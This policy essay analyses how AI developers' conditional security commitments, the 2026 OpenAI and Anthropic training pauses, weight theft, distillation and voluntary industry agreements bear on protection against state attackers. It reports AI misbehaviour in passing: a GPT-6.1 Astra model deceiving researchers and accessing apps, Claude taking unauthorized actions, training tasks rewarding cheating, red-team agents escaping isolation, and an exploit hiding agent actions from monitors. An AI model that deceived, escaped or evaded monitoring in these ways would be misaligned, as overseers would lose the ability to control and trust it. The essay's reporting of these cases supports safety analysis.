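Under its policy, Google can accept less security than it recommends if its safeguards "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". This exception applies to every capability in the policy, including fully automated AI research, for which Google recommends SL4.

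Google doesn't say which comparable model sets the standard. Suppose three developers protect similar models at SL2, SL3 and SL4, and all of them use the clause. If they compared themselves with the least secure developer, SL2 would be enough for everyone. If they compared themselves with the most secure, the other two would have to improve. If they used the average, the developer at SL4 could lower its security.

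Even if all three started at the same level, the clause would give none of them a reason to improve, because each would already match the others. They could all stay at SL2 and call their security adequate. If one developer cut its security, that could also give the next a reason to do the same.

When rivals are equal, the clause reasonably lets Google avoid an expensive upgrade that would reduce the state's chances by only a couple of percentage points. It should have little effect when Google has a clear lead, because no comparable model would exist. Google could reduce the danger of a downward spiral by naming the strongest comparable developer as the standard, or by setting a minimum level that it would keep whatever others did.

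Google's and Anthropic's conditions could also reinforce each other. If Google judged security below SL4 adequate because Anthropic's was no better, Anthropic could decide that its promise did not apply because not every competitor was careful enough. Both could truthfully describe SL4 as an industry-wide task without either providing it.

### Why rivals' security is hard to observe

A conditional promise works only if companies can tell whether the condition holds. Developers publish little about their defences, partly because the details could help attackers. A lack of reported thefts doesn't show that a company is secure, since the most serious state operations often stay secret. Two developers claiming SL3 may also have quite different protections, because Google follows only RAND's goals for each level.

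Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply and will have to use its judgement. In the waiting example, spending $500 million is worthwhile for a developer with one competitor if it thinks the competitor is at least 53 per cent likely to be protected. With two competitors, it must be about 74 per cent sure that each is protected. A developer can therefore stay unprotected even if it believes that each of its rivals is probably secure.

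Outside checks could raise that confidence. Kunreuther and Heal examine remedies for interdependent risks, including third-party inspections, liability, insurance, fines and subsidies. Anthropic wants independent bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, first through voluntary schemes and eventually through internationally coordinated regulation.

In the racing model, however, more openness between teams increases danger, because a team that knows how far behind it is can work out how many precautions to abandon. An inspector might avoid this by confirming that a developer meets a security standard without revealing how capable its models are. But Anthropic's promise about its lead depends on evidence of rivals' capabilities, and that information could intensify a race.

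### The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 change

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund set out the arguments for and against this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

Critics of the change can argue that Anthropic's old promise to pause was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to do so. Breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and possibly action from regulators. An actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others towards a common solution. Anthropic is unlikely to have that effect if it admits in a report that the risk is too high but carries on. Some people also trust Anthropic less because it let them think the promise was binding. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may now weaken their own commitments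 without adding anything in return. Critics can also ask why Anthropic doesn't campaign harder for regulation if it thinks only collective action will work.

The case for the change is that the old promise was already conditional, because it made an exception for a less careful rival. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it might have had to pause and fall behind, or use the exception and argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. It also had a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very costly safeguards. The new policy states those limits more openly and lowers none of the existing protections. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. Its promise to match better safeguards could encourage developers to compete on safety.

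Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think the collective action problem is real and prefer honesty about it to promises a company won't keep. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

One of their observations matters especially for security against states. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. If developers could see each other's security, the two policies might often lead to the same result. But the evidence is usually unclear, and the new policy then favours less protection than the old one did.

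The theft example supports the defenders if Anthropic has two equally capable and poorly protected rivals, because a long pause to reach SL4 could then cost it a great deal and reduce the state's chances of theft by only 2.4 points. It supports the critics if Anthropic is ahead, or if its decision would persuade a second developer to act, because the benefit is then far larger.

Both sides might accept Williams and Freund's suggestion that Anthropic commit unconditionally to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. Such a commitment for security would let Anthropic prepare for SL4 without promising to pause, and Anthropic would lose less of its lead if it later had to finish the work in a hurry.

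## What happened when AI companies tightened security in 2025 and 2026

Economic models can show when a careful developer would fall behind its rivals, but not how far one has fallen behind in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some evidence of this. Both tightened security in 2025, and in 2026 both paused part of their work so that they could improve their safeguards, while competitors carried on. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because the companies chose when to pause, for how long, and what to publish about it.

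### The controls of 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, after publishing a non-binding list of planned security controls the previous October. Under this plan, staff would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would use tools that did not give them access to the weights, and staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to sweep its premises for surveillance equipment and to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders.

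The rule about approved software resembles one that RAND introduces only at SL4, so a company defending itself against criminals may already be paying for some of the defenses it would need against states.

Anthropic later called the cost of these safeguards reasonable in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), but it gave no figures and was judging its own decision. The claim is a little more credible because the same post argues that one company may be unable to provide stronger safeguards, which gave Anthropic some reason to stress how hard the earlier ones had been. Anthropic's claim applies only to protection against sub-state attackers.

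OpenAI tightened its internal secrecy at about the same time. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was dividing sensitive projects into "tents". Staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing the project in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on isolated computers and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

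One person told the newspaper that access was all or nothing at first, which made work difficult, but that more people had since received the information they needed. This supports the claim that secrecy can slow research, and it suggests that some of the burden fades as a company learns who needs access. However, this is a single anonymous account that doesn't measure lost output and mostly concerns research ideas rather than model weights.

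### Which work stopped in 2026

The interruptions of 2026 are better documented. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI described its own in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its September post on Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra. The length of OpenAI's September pause comes from a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

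| Company and period | What stopped | How long | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from early April | Most new product features; about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Until early summer for most teams | Protection from well-resourced attackers and control of its own AI agents |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments in which it trains models | About a month | Removing faults that rewarded cheating |
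| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and some cyber tests | Several weeks; some environments still on hold on 31 August | Control of its own models |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Control of its own models |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal Astra work that missed new security requirements | Varied; a significant number of tasks still on hold on 18 August | Control of the model and protection of its weights |
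| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No start date published | Control of its own models |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Control of its own models |

None of these interruptions stopped a whole company. In a later statement about its summer pause, OpenAI said it "did not halt all research". Smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI moved safety research into the more secure environments first. On 1 September, it had restarted the largest run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

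Anthropic's April reorganisation is the most relevant to protection against states. Anthropic began it before the summer's incidents, partly because it considered its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict security criteria before returning to its usual work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported.

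### What the companies said it cost

OpenAI's account is much less reassuring than Anthropic's remark about ASL-3. The company wrote in August that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't say how many experiments it had lost or how long any project was delayed, but this is the most direct statement from a developer that tighter security slowed its research.

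OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing it monitors (the computing used to run models), though the share varies widely between tasks. If a company spent a hypothetical $1 billion a year on that computing, monitoring would add $200 million.

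That is about twenty times the relative overhead of Anthropic's newest misuse classifiers, but the two systems do different jobs. The classifiers look for dangerous content in customers' conversations, while OpenAI's monitors follow long sequences of actions by agents. Neither percentage measures the cost of protecting model weights from state attackers.

Anthropic did not publish the cost of moving its engineers. If 150 engineers spent three months on security and each was paid $1 million a year, their wages would come to about $38 million. This rough estimate leaves out the researchers who changed jobs, and Anthropic may have lost more from the product features it didn't build. But the wages alone would be a small expense for a leading developer.

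Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this claim in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't say which decisions reduced Anthropic's lead or by how much.

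### Release dates and revenue after the pauses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within days of restarting its largest training run. It has said that it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but has not said by how long. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI reportedly cancelled it because it had ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers during internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

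OpenAI presented the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new top model than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October it would have released GPT-6.1.

OpenAI did lose some ground before then. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon launched at a lower price and overtook GPT-6 Astra on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports these comparisons and lists the scores at the November launch as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

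OpenAI had moved back ahead of Google within weeks, with a model priced 20 per cent below its previous top model. Anthropic, which led the index, had also paused training that summer and had taken about 150 engineers off product work in the spring. This is evidence against the strongest version of the unilateral disadvantage argument, in which a developer that slows down for safety soon loses the lead. The interruptions may still have reduced Anthropic's lead.

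Revenue is a poorer guide to what a pause cost, because both companies' revenue was already growing fast before the summer, and most of OpenAI's customers in September would have been paying for models trained before its pauses. The reported figures may also not be comparable. Axios reported on 29 September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, while The Business Times had put it at over $40 billion in August. Such a large rise in about seven weeks suggests the two reports measured different things.

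### Why the pauses can't settle the argument

Most of the work in the table was meant to control the companies' own AI agents, and none of it tested SL4. Blocked internet connections, isolated systems and fewer standing privileges would also hinder a thief, but they don't protect against planted staff or altered hardware. SL4 could cost more than either OpenAI or Anthropic paid in 2026.

The overlap still affects the cost argument. A developer that has to contain its own agents needs some of the same isolation and monitoring that it would need against state hackers, and once it has paid for these, they are no longer an extra cost of planning for states. Anthropic now lists theft of its weights alongside two newer dangers: its own models escaping and outsiders using AI to break in. If developers keep strengthening containment for those reasons, the remaining step to SL4 should shrink.

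The timing makes it hard to measure how far tighter security set companies back against their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in August, so neither can serve as the less cautious company in a comparison. Google's gain on OpenAI in the autumn better fits the theory that caution lets rivals catch up, but OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably contributed, and the reason for that decision was the model's behavior, not a new security rule. Google might also have caught up anyway.

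The interruptions may have been short because the companies feared their rivals. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the summer pause and argued that pacing means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Axios added that nothing guaranteed either company would allow itself enough time. If companies choose only delays they can withstand, the small losses that followed don't show that they could also withstand a six-month delay to reach SL4.

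During its April freeze, Anthropic also flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults, including tasks that were broken or that a model could complete by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Those repairs probably improved later models, making up for some of the lost time. A company that spent the same month installing hardware limits on outgoing data would not get this benefit.

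OpenAI and Anthropic could make this evidence much more useful by publishing the planned and actual dates of each delayed training run, with the reason for each delay. Outsiders could then tell how many days of delay were spent on securing model weights and how many on the behaviour of agents.

### Thefts and intrusions at AI developers

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The known cases involve other losses.

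In early 2023, a hacker entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in 2024, reporting that the hacker hadn't got into the systems where OpenAI built its models and that executives believed he was a private individual. Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He was not accused of taking a model's weights.

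The largest reported losses of AI capabilities to Chinese companies happened through queries to the models. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) warned that six China-based AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms trained imitations on the models' answers and did not obtain copies of the weights.

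An air gap around the weights would not stop distillation while the developer kept selling access to the model. Blocking suspicious accounts is only a partial remedy, because foreign buyers have also purchased logs of other people's conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). China's government rejects the accusations. If the accusations are true, distillation lowers the value of SL4 somewhat, since a rival can get part of the benefit of a theft without stealing the weights. But an imitation is usually weaker than the original, and it doesn't let a state alter the original or remove its safeguards.

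The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that states can't or don't want to steal weights, because top state operations usually stay secret and a developer may not notice that someone has copied a file.

Tests in 2026 also found weaknesses that a capable intruder might have used. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's statement, they found no trivially exploitable route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. Two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after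 security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't checked the repairs.

In December, the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale, citing two unnamed people, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. That would leave both companies well short of protection against states, even after the year's work. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. If the report is accurate, the spending so far by two of the richest developers doesn't include the full cost of SL4.

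### Attempts to act together

Google and Anthropic both say strong security works best, or works only, if the rest of the field adopts it. Developers tried several times to act together in the second half of 2026, and those attempts give some idea of whether field-wide adoption is realistic.

The first was an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted time for several things, including better security, and warned that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic cites the same disadvantage in its policy. The letter shows that many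 insiders believe the disadvantage exists, but it doesn't measure it.

OpenAI acted alone soon afterwards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. The lack of an agreement didn't prevent action, at least for a pause of a few weeks.

In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's position, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies did not need to slow down together.

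The promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access was easy to copy, and a rival quickly did so. Keeping the promise has been harder. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Closer outside scrutiny can therefore conflict with protecting research ideas, even when a company wants both.

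In his second essay, Amodei called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and wrote that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might take the lead.

Three voluntary agreements followed in just under ten weeks.

| Agreement | Companies | Main promises | Standard for security against states |
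|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls and independent audits | None reported |
| Paris call, 9 November | Seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI | Independent assessments, incident reporting and ways to interrupt models | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, December | Several, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Ten principles for human-centred AI | None reported |

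The White House accord is the most specific. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its signatories and describe its commitments as voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord part of a self-regulatory approach. In December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

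These controls mainly cover what models do. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House described them as monitoring alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company could satisfy that description and still leave its weights exposed to a foreign intelligence service. The auditors could also check weight security if the companies and the government gave them a standard for it, such as SL4.

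The other two agreements commit their signatories to less. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency specified no timetable or penalties for the Paris call. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British-American conference organisation, drafted the Dumfries House Principles after a meeting with King Charles III, and companies agreed to them after about two months of negotiation.

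Leading developers can evidently sign common promises within months when the promises are voluntary and fairly cheap, but these agreements didn't test whether they could agree on an expensive security standard. Google and Anthropic have each recommended SL4 to the industry for the most dangerous models, though neither is reported to have proposed it as a joint commitment during the autumn's negotiations. Calling such a commitment "out of reach" is therefore a prediction about a negotiation that hasn't taken place.

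Self-interest might make such a negotiation easier. Major Western developers pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation, which takes customers from each of them. Theft of weights by a foreign competitor would threaten them in a similar way. But protecting weights is much more expensive than countering distillation, and a company that delays can hope the thief will target another developer.

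An agreement also wouldn't need to include every developer. Companies that publish their models' weights, such as Moonshot AI, have no reason to guard them after release, but their models have trailed the best closed ones by several months. The few companies ahead of them could protect that lead by adopting SL4 together, as long as none of the group remained easy to steal from.
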